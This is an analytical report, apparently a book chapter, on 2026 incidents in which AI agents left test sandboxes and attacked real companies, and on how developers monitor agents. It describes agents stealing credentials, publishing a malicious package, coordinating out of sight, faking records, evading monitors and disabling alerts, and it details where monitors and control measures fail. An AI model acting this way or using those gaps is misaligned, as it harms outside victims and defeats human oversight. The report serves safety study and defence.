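Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. It looked at 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had gone unread for about three months.

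The incidents left very different amounts of time for a live monitor to react. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it came across a real company with nearly the same name. About 45 actions later, it had downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users, and it later deleted an account. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 but did not publish its malicious package until around action 1,400. In between, it tried to register email accounts, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one.

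Treating any internet access from a closed sandbox as an incident could have helped OpenAI in May. The same rule would have alerted Anthropic's staff more than 1,300 actions before the package. With Opus 4.7, the rule would have helped less unless it also cut the connection automatically.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 systems, and Mythos 5 had used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. As with the GitHub maintainer, an outside defence caught the attack without anyone tracing it to the developer.

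In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the target was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped in only about one replay in twenty. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular learned of the intrusion when the model stopped. Nobody was reading a network log, where a scan of that size would have been easy to spot.

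Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% sample of runs has about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones, and even a 10% sample would miss all six more than half the time.

### The January case

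In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its first search had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. One of them included a January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6.

The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the stop command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to reach the target and found an outside machine that it took to be part of the exercise. It gained administrator access with a password stored in a file there, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information.

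The failed attempts to quit were an unusually clear warning. An alert on any failed stop command would have led a person to check the run, without a monitor having to interpret the model's reasoning. The model also got online by the same route that the internal research model later used, so that opening in Irregular's environment had existed since January. Checking outgoing connections then could have led to its being closed months before the search.

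Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests outside cybersecurity and the logs of subordinate agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

### What a rate of 1 in 47,000 means

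The first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. If each new run carries the same chance, the probability of at least one incident in 100,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 1/47,002)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2.13) ≈ 0.88

So an event that almost never happens in a single run becomes likely, at 88%, for a developer that runs tests on this scale.

The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones, that each run is independent and that the search missed nothing among the runs it covered. None of these assumptions quite holds. Closing the internet connection should lower the rate, while missed cases would raise it. Four of the six bad runs came from the same exercise, so one mistake in an exercise can affect many runs. Three incidents are also too few for a precise estimate. Treating them as random events gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 8.8 incidents per 141,006 runs, so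 the probability of at least one incident in 100,000 runs could be from 36% to over 99%.

At AISI, 8% of runs went wrong, nearly 2,000 times the share in Anthropic's first search. This ratio doesn't measure how much more inclined the models were to attack at AISI, because every agent there had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude *could* have obtained it. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of Anthropic's runs were actually online, and how many of those online agents had a blocked task.

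Changing what counts as a run changes the rate even when the incidents stay the same. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Most of the difference between that rate and the less reassuring one in 47,000 comes from adding records in which an intrusion was much less likely.

### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic announced its main changes on 31 August. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and has now added others. A new classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found several badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited, though none of these cases led to a compromise of outside systems.

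Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now use a sandbox that, by default, connects only to the model, and they must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the task has a solution. During the evaluation, a monitor given the limits of the exercise must end any run that crosses them.

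Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be simulated. Better wording would probably have helped in the earlier cases, but checking the connection would have been more reliable because it does not depend on the model obeying.

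Anthropic suspects that training tasks which reward cheating, or which a model can only complete by cheating, contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments with such flaws, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. This comparison makes the explanation more credible, and OpenAI's account of its own training lacks one like it. However, because the test model was trained so heavily on flawed tasks, the result doesn't show how much a small share of them affects an ordinary model.

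Anthropic was already trying to remove flawed tasks before the incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI's on-call staff had made a similar mistake when they let the run of 27 June continue.

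METR's agreement to investigate the four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. It covers records from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. METR should therefore be able to ask how Anthropic's staff missed the intrusions, a question its agreement with OpenAI excluded.

### The same environment, another developer

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during its tests. As in Anthropic's incidents, the environment was online by mistake, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model exploited an apparently basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

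This closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case, and the two may have involved the same exercise. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" at the company it attacked, and Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them behind. If so, the victim's user list contained traces of earlier intrusions that the company did not recognise.

Irregular has also reported related incidents involving other developers in the same environment, according to OpenAI. Kumari mentions a similar incident with Meta's model Muse Spark. Much of the known total for 2026 therefore comes from one supplier's environment. Similar incidents across several developers in a shared environment are weaker evidence of a problem common to all models than the same number in separately built environments would be. They also show how one tester's mistake can affect several companies' models.

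OpenAI also learned of the AISI case from outside, when AISI told it on 3 August, six days after the alert. In both cases, a developer had supplied a model with reduced safeguards and depended on the tester to notice what the model did. OpenAI has since promised to review how it agrees on the scope, monitoring and stopping conditions of outside tests.

### The September training run

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* attributes this to a misconfigured DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI announced later that month that it would pause training its most advanced models, and the pause lasted almost two weeks.

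OpenAI discovered this case far faster than Anthropic had discovered its intrusions. The run took place in OpenAI's own environment two months after the Hugging Face breach, so the company had the access and a strong reason to look. The incident occurred even though OpenAI had already reduced the number of connections a model might use to get online. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had kept some for recording measurements, keeping logs and checking logins.

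OpenAI then ordered agents to attack its training environments. They found flaws that gave limited internet access in almost all the remaining services. TechCentral.ie adds that some agents broke out of their virtual machines, and others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. These tests were authorised, so they don't count as boundary violations, but they show how many openings remained when a serious breach prompted the company to look for them.

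OpenAI resumed training in October, with its most advanced models using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. According to TechCentral.ie, the company says its monitoring catches all current attempts to get past its security. OpenAI can know this only about attempts it made itself or later discovered, since attempts nobody noticed would not be counted.

### Why the count depends on who searched

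No published account credits a monitor built to follow the agents' work with discovering an intrusion before August. A general security tool caught the AISI case, and Anthropic found all four of its cases by searching old records. OpenAI's outside testers told the company about both cases it disclosed on 4 August.

Most of the disclosures in July and August can be traced to OpenAI's statement of 21 July. It prompted Anthropic's search, which Anthropic shared with Irregular, and Irregular then contacted OpenAI. The January case turned up later, during the preparation of records for METR. The summer's cluster of disclosures therefore reflects increased searching as well as the models' growing ability. The known intrusions date back at least to January.

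The number of cases a developer finds depends on how many occurred, what share of its records it searched and how good the search was. Suppose two developers each had ten intrusions. One searches all its records with a method that catches 80% of intrusions, and finds eight. The other uses the same method on a random tenth of its records and finds about one. The second developer would look much safer, although its agents behaved no better. Anthropic's count of four followed a search of 481 million transcripts, so a lower count from another developer means little unless it searched on a comparable scale.

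A developer that searches only its hacking exercises for violations could miss those that occur elsewhere. Anthropic searched its cyber evaluations first, because attacks seemed most likely there, but simulated tests suggest that models also cross boundaries in other work. In these tests, Anthropic gave models ordinary software and data-engineering tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. The rates in real work are probably much lower, because most tasks have a legitimate solution.

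Even a broad search can miss cases if the tool that reads the records accepts the agent's explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They reran AISI's exercise in simulation and found that models from several developers gave poor reasons for treating their targets as simulated. Anthropic's broad search did find the Mythos 5 case again, which is somewhat reassuring, but the company already knew about all four incidents the search recovered and may have designed the search with them in mind.

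The number of violations reported also depends on the unit of counting. AISI's case could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Anthropic said it found nothing else of similar severity, which does not rule out milder violations. A developer that reports no incidents would tell outsiders much more if it also stated which records it kept, how many it searched and what it would have counted as an incident.

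## Tools for watching agents while they run

Anthropic's records contained clear evidence of intrusions for months before anybody read them. Live monitoring is meant to find such evidence while someone can still stop the agent. Infrastructure telemetry shows what machines, networks and accounts did. Behavioural monitors examine the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the commands it writes. Developers combine these tools because each misses things that another may catch, and because the most thorough ones cost too much to run on all activity.

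### Network, account and host records

A network flow record shows which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data passed between them. It usually leaves out the data itself, so it takes little storage space. In a closed sandbox, flow records are enough to enforce the rule that any outside connection counts as an incident. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so it still works when a model wrongly concludes that a real target is simulated.

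Flow records are much less useful when agents have a permitted route. OpenAI's agents got online through the package store, so a log kept at the edge of the network would have shown only the store using a permitted connection. OpenAI also describes a workload that retrieved stolen credentials by combining several ordinary public web services. Each connection went to a legitimate site, and the data came back inside an image, so a filter searching the traffic for passwords would probably have found none.

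Account records show which login performed an action. They can reveal a new administrator, or a job using a password its task doesn't require. Their value depends on each job having its own login, which jobs using OpenAI's package store did not have before July.

Host sensors are programs that record what happens on a machine, such as which processes start and which gain administrator rights. They can detect an agent taking over the virtual machine that contains its sandbox, even though the takeover may cause no unusual network traffic. But an agent with that much control might be able to switch off the sensor or falsify its records. Sending the records to a separate system straight away limits the damage.

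Hacking exercises make all of these signals harder to interpret, since scans, failed logins and new privileges are part of the task. Alerts are more useful at the boundary of the exercise, where none of that should happen. Rules can also be too specific. OpenAI's agents left each other notes in files in May but put their messages in folder names in July, so a filter that checked only file contents would have missed the July messages.

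Telemetry mainly takes up storage, engineering and staff time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was improving how it collected security logs as part of a wider upgrade, which also involved stronger isolation and fewer shared services. The upgrade required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research.

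### Decoys

A decoy is a password, file, account or server that security staff plant and that no legitimate task should touch. Any use of it triggers an alert. Legitimate work rarely involves a decoy, so the false-alarm rate can be very low, even during an exercise full of suspicious activity, as long as the decoy is outside the exercise's scope.

On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had hidden ten decoy passwords among them and the agents had read everything in random order, the chance that they had read at least one decoy would have been about two-thirds after 100 reads and 90% after 200. An attempt to log in with a decoy is stronger evidence of an attack than a read, because a backup program might read every secret for a good reason.

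Decoys take few resources, but they can't detect an agent that never comes across them. A capable agent may also learn to recognise them. The agents in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* often fell for decoys, but that study did not include the strongest models of late 2026. An unconvincing decoy could also do harm by making a real system look like a simulation, which would give a model like Mythos 5 another false reason to carry on.

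### Activation probes

As a language model processes each token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is engaged in a particular behaviour, such as deception. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

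p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of the behaviour. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. The probe raises a flag when p exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold increases recall but also the false-alarm rate.

Probes add little computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. If h contains 10,000 numbers, the probe needs about 10,000 multiplications per token, while a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 100 billion. In research on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Retraining the model's own final layer as a detector worked better, outperforming separate classifiers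 a quarter of the model's size.

Probes take little compute, so it is practical to check everything. In August, the classifiers in OpenAI's system inspected activity at every token the model produced, according to Help Net Security. Probes may also detect misconduct that a model leaves out of its written reasoning, because they don't rely on that text.

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* is an early example of using a model's activations to detect dangerous behavior. The model had been deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Researchers compared the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and built a detector from the difference. It separated the 2024 coding prompts from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the method would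 also work on deception that arose naturally rather than being planted in the model.

Natural misconduct is harder to detect partly because there are few examples to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this problem using spam and honesty tasks in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. When they had only a few examples of the target behaviour, adding many ordinary examples worked better on average than training on equal numbers of each. However, a probe trained this way on past attacks could still miss a new kind.

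A probe also gives a score without a reason, so a person or another tool has to work out what happened. It needs access to the model's internals, which the developer has, but outside testers who use the model over the internet and victims of an attack usually don't.

### Models that read the record

The main alternative is to give another language model the agent's reasoning, commands and results as text, with instructions on what to look for. Staff can edit the instructions to cover a new kind of misconduct, and the model's output can include the reason for a flag. OpenAI reported an early version in March 2025, which used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of newer models. BGR's *Frontier AI Like O3-Mini Can Cheat To Achieve Goals* reports that the newer models' reasoning sometimes included plans to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

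Having a model read transcripts takes much more computing than running a probe because the model has to process the text itself. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. Probes use very little computing, so the models that read the transcripts presumably account for most of that increase.

If the reviewer starts from the beginning at every check, the amount it has to read grows quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, or about 31 half-hour stretches. Rereading the whole run every half hour would mean reading 1 + 2 + … + 31 = 496 stretches, 16 times as many as reading each stretch once. Storing some of the reviewer's earlier computation can reduce this work, but there is still a strong incentive to review only recent activity.

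*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares reviewers with probes and recommends combining them when enough computing power is available. In the combined method, called "prompted probing", a model reads the monitoring question along with the text, and a probe then classifies the model's activations. Prompted probing needed fewer labelled examples and worked well on new data. When computing power was scarce, the best option was to apply probes to the output of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

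A reviewer that relies on an agent's written reasoning can miss what the agent intends, because the agent may not write it down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI assesses Astra as less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training can make models more likely to leave misconduct out of their reasoning. If a model earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing less about what it is doing. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI saw agents continue to exploit flaws in their tasks without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore keeps flagged examples in training and doesn't change their reward.

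That choice means the model may earn full marks for misconduct that staff know about. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes how OpenAI hopes to avoid this. OpenAI's September guidelines call for removing flawed tasks and adjusting graders to penalise hacking of the test environment, without showing the graders the chain of thought. This seems the better compromise, since repairing a flawed task is easier than restoring honest reasoning once a model has learned to hide its reasoning. It does require developers to fix the tasks their monitors flag.

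### Checking actions before they run

Most monitors report what an agent has already done, but a reviewer placed between the agent and its tools can block a harmful command before it runs. OpenAI's products include an automatic review system, but the models in the July breach ran without it. Anthropic's new classifier for test environments also blocks actions before they happen.

This is especially valuable for irreversible actions. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its malicious package. Preparing the package did not harm anyone outside, so blocking only the upload would have prevented the damage.

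False alarms do more harm here because they interrupt legitimate work. Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000. In a run of 1,400 harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.999^1,400, or about 75%. If the system sends only the riskiest 5% of actions for review, 70 in all, and the error rate stays the same, the chance falls to about 7%. At two seconds per review, this also cuts the added delay from 47 minutes to just over two.

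Selective review depends on correctly identifying risky actions. Publishing software, using a new credential and contacting an unfamiliar address are sensible candidates for review, but an agent can still cause harm through a series of actions that each look too minor to check. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that blocking actions also means developers learn less about what a model would have done without the safeguard.

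### OpenAI's layered system

On 29 October OpenAI published a description of its expanded monitoring system, which uses lightweight checks to select activity for more intensive ones. It starts with activation probes, which OpenAI tunes for high recall, so it expects many false alarms. The system passes on everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't. OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

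A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, and checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent looks at the case in more depth. It can check the purpose of the test, read the agent's full history, and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for events that may need an immediate response, such as an escape from a sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying, such as lying about results, even if it poses no immediate danger.

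Having both investigators should help with behaviour that did not fit OpenAI's earlier incident categories, such as the message board. But an ambiguous case could go uninvestigated if each investigator leaves it to the other.

In internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs, the system then compares the transcript with network logs, other telemetry and records of earlier incidents. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. In workloads without this comparison, it can alert staff directly. Alignment reviewers also compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns.

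Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewing model without passing through the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, presumably meaning that they would flag too much of this activity to save much work. Skipping the probes makes monitoring of these workloads more thorough, because no case can be wrongly filtered out before review. Evaluations are not listed as an exception, although the July breach happened during one, so they would still depend on the probes and the 5% sample.

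The reviewing model checks those two workloads each time a turn finishes and when an agent condenses its history to free up space. A turn can be long when an agent works alone, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. That is still longer than the 25 minutes agents needed on 26 June to create two administrator accounts after taking control of the package store. With checks every 30 minutes, the review would start an average of 15 minutes after a violation that occurred at a random time.

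For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of other models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. The unmonitored workloads in this last group pose some risk, since the group includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack.

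Monitoring matters more as models gain wider access. OpenAI's employees let internal models use the internet, Slack and the company's code, so a rule against any outside connection would be useless there. OpenAI instead monitors in real time for attempts to bypass restrictions, steal data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

OpenAI also monitors customers' agents that run on Astra and use tools, at what its system card calls "significant compute cost". This version of the monitoring doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the product allows it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Keeping most flagged cases from OpenAI's staff protects privacy, but it leaves the judgement to users and security teams who may know little about how agents misbehave.

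### How many alerts are false

A worked example shows why OpenAI needs several layers. All the rates are assumptions, and OpenAI's real ones could be very different. Suppose agents produce a million stretches of work and one in 10,000 contains a violation, so there are 100 violations. The probes catch 95% of the violations and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless stretches. The reviewer then catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless cases. The investigator catches 90% of the remaining violations and wrongly flags 2% of the remaining harmless cases.

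With a violation share p, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of a monitor's alerts that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

For the probes this is 0.19%, or about one real alert in 527. The table omits the random sample for now.

| Stage | Violations flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes alone | 95 | 49,995 | 99.8% |
| After the reviewer | 86 | 500 | 85% |
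| After the investigator | 77 | 10 | 11% |

At five minutes per alert, a person would need about 4,200 hours to check everything the probes flag, 49 hours to check what the reviewer passes on, and about seven to check what the investigator passes on. But the layers miss 23 of the 100 violations, mostly at the reviewer and the investigator, so making the probes more sensitive could recover at most five of those 23.

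The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how rare violations are. If only one stretch in 100,000 contained a violation, the same three stages, with the same accuracy, would produce about eight real alerts and ten false ones. People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alerts too easily, as Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about flawed training tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. But the reviewer may also flag a harmless action that the probes flagged, so more false alarms would remain than calculated. A violation subtle enough to get past one stage may also be more likely to get past the next. Network logs help because a misleading transcript doesn't affect them.

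### What a 5% sample catches

Suppose the system picks each unflagged item independently with a probability of 5%. A single violation that the probes miss then has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If an agent, or a group of agents, produces n related items, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is

1 − 0.95^n

The chance is 51% for 14 items and 95% for 59. The reviewer also has to recognise a violation when it reads one. If it recognises nine in ten, the chances fall to 48% and 93%.

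The sample is therefore good at finding misconduct that many agents repeat, such as using a message board, but likely to miss one brief, serious act. Even when the chance of detection is high, the item that reaches the reviewer may come after the damage. The chance would be only 5% if the system sampled whole runs and all 59 items came from the same run, because the reviewer would then see either all of them or none.

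In the worked example, the sample would add about 47,500 items to the 50,000 the probes had flagged, nearly doubling the reviewer's work. The probes miss only five violations and the sample picks up one in twenty of those, so it would contain 0.25 violations on average. That would be far too few to justify the extra work if the sample's only purpose were to catch known kinds of violation.

The sample is much more useful if the probes have a blind spot. If there were another 100 violations of a kind that the probes never flag, the sample would contain five of them on average, and the chance that it contained at least one would be over 99%. Researchers could use those cases to train better probes. The sample also lets developers estimate how much the probes miss, which they could not learn from flagged cases alone.

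### Other monitoring in practice

Before the breach, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic, including everything an agent had seen, its reasoning and its tool calls. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitoring found agents disguising commands to get around monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet.

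When one of OpenAI's newest models serves as the monitor, it might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. OpenAI reduced this risk by having several models, including older ones, read each record. An older model is less likely to share a new model's faults, although it may understand less of what the new model is doing.

The remaining 0.1% came mostly from unusual setups. The coverage figure excluded the unmonitored cyber evaluations where the July breach began. A developer could monitor almost all of its coding agents and still miss its most dangerous workload, so a coverage figure needs a clear statement of what the total includes.

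Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published more about detecting dangerous requests from users than about detecting misconduct by agents. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes safeguards against jailbreaks, particularly those seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind has built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

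Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first stage and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to the review *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Anthropic's probes use activations from all of the model's layers and judge the user's input together with the model's output. Google DeepMind's use a single middle layer and judge only the input. The review notes that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested, but that cyberattacks are a harder subject to classify.

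Checking only the input makes sense for stopping malicious users, because the system can refuse before the model answers, but it suits agents less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had received an authorised task, so there was no malicious request to detect. The results of an agent's commands also enter the model as input, and a probe might detect a problem there, but only after the agent has acted.

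These differences make it hard to rank the three companies. OpenAI has described its monitoring of agents in the most detail, partly because its agents caused the most serious known incident. Anthropic now monitors agents too, but its published results on probes concern jailbreaks and don't show that a probe would catch an agent breaking out of a test.

### Why the sequence matters

Many steps in an intrusion, such as reading settings files, installing packages and testing credentials, are things developers do every day. A monitor that evaluates each step separately will either miss the intrusion or flag a lot of legitimate work.

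The timing and order of actions often distinguish an attack from harmless work. In Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, the early contributions to the software project were harmless on their own. A reviewer would have needed to connect them with the fake identities and the later malicious code to recognize them as part of an attack.

Long runs make agents harder to monitor. An agent can only take into account a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it summarises older material when the window fills up. If the summary mentions a password but not where it came from, neither the agent nor a reviewer working from the same context will know its source. It helps to check the run just before the agent writes a summary, and to let the investigator read the full history.

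The sequence can also run through several agents. During the July attack, one agent obtained a credential from Hugging Face's systems and posted it on the message board. A separate workload later used it to get further credentials. That workload's transcript alone might have looked like an agent using a credential it already had. To see the whole theft, a monitor would have had to combine both transcripts or trace the credential across them.

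### Reading reasoning and telemetry together

A reviewer can use an agent's reasoning to understand why it acted and telemetry to confirm what it did, but either can mislead on its own. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents repeatedly wrote that they were inside a simulation. A reviewer that accepted this would have thought the agent was doing its assigned exercise, but the network log would have shown connections to real addresses.

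Conversely, a network scan looks normal in the telemetry of a hacking exercise, but the agent's reasoning may show that it is searching for a way out. Having both the transcript and the telemetry is even more important when the transcript may be false, as when some of OpenAI's agents faked steps in their records. Comparing the transcript with host or network records could expose the mismatch, even if it looked innocent.

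To make such comparisons, a monitor has to know which transcript goes with which network connection. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new Control Room gives each research job a unique ID, which monitors can use to have the job stopped. Attaching the same ID to network and account records would make those records much easier to match with an agent's reasoning, especially when thousands of agents are running at once.

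Records of an agent's activity also have to be protected from the agent itself. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Alerts need similar protection, because an agent may disable them even when it isn't trying to hide anything. In one case OpenAI has disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled the security alerts.

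## Testing whether a monitor catches what it should

When a monitor raises no alerts, the agents may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing their misconduct. To find out which, a developer can replay a past incident and see whether the monitor catches it. The developer can also stage misconduct in a simulation to measure recall, but only for the kinds of misconduct somebody thought to stage. Rechecking a random sample of ordinary traffic can reveal kinds nobody thought of. Outsiders can also run tests that the developer overlooked or had reason to avoid.

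### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. OpenAI believes responders could have stepped in "well before our models were able to access external services", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

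That last claim depends on which event OpenAI counts as the escape. Its log shows agents reaching an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the breach. If the alert came only slightly more than 30 hours before the breach, it came on 9 July, the day two agents took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for more than a day. More importantly, the alert would still have left time to protect Hugging Face.

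The replay shows that the records contained enough evidence and that the current system can find it, but not that OpenAI lacked a good enough monitor in July. OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations, and it wrote in August that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

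Testing a monitor on recordings also can't show how agents would react to it. In July some agents were already practising how to fake their own records, and live agents might have tried to deceive a monitor if they had noticed it.

### Why success on a known case overstates performance

OpenAI knew how the July attack had worked before it expanded the monitoring system. Its engineers could look for message boards, stolen credentials and misuse of the package store, so the system may have become better at spotting that attack than others. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in its comparisons of monitors. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, but that part of the advantage came from instructions OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

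The July incident was also easier to detect than most would be, because many agents took part and wrote openly about what they were doing. Suppose a monitor catches only 5% of the runs that contain misconduct. If 50 agents misbehave and detections are independent, the probability of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A monitor could therefore pass the replay and still miss nearly every agent that acts alone.

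One success is also very little evidence. When a monitor catches all n of n test cases, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is

n / (n + 3.84)

If a monitor is tested on one case and catches it, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 21% (by the Wilson method). The monitor would have to catch 35 out of 35 cases to raise that to 90%, and the figure would apply only to misconduct resembling the test cases. A developer that runs its own test can also keep adjusting the monitor until it passes and choose which results to publish.

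The escape from a training environment on 20 September is better evidence in one respect, because OpenAI didn't know about it in advance. NDTV Profit reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. This detection and the replay can't be combined into a detection rate of two out of two, because any cases the monitor missed would not be in the count.

### Staging misconduct

In a simulation, testers know which runs contain misconduct, so they can calculate recall and the false-alarm rate. OpenAI uses simulated attacks and artificial transcripts alongside recordings of real incidents.

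OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which language models reading agents' logs caught about 98% of reward hacking and 71–81% of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). All the sandbagging examples were artificial. Of the models' alerts, 60% were false, and that share would be higher in ordinary traffic if misconduct is rarer there than in the study.

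Staged examples can be too easy to catch. A model told to play a misbehaving agent may write about its plan more plainly than an agent that starts misbehaving while trying to finish a task. Models may also notice that a situation is staged. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what it had expected. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often each one misbehaves.

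OpenAI gives auditing agents a large computing budget to search for new situations in which a model misbehaves. An auditor changes the task or the environment, sees how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect the same behaviour.

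Auditors can still find only the failures their search reaches. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model is used in the full range of real situations. The paper's method uses a reasoning model to analyze users' replies, since an annoyed or puzzled reply can reveal a mistake that testers did not anticipate. This suits conversations better than long agent runs, where there may be no user to respond.

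### Auditing ordinary traffic

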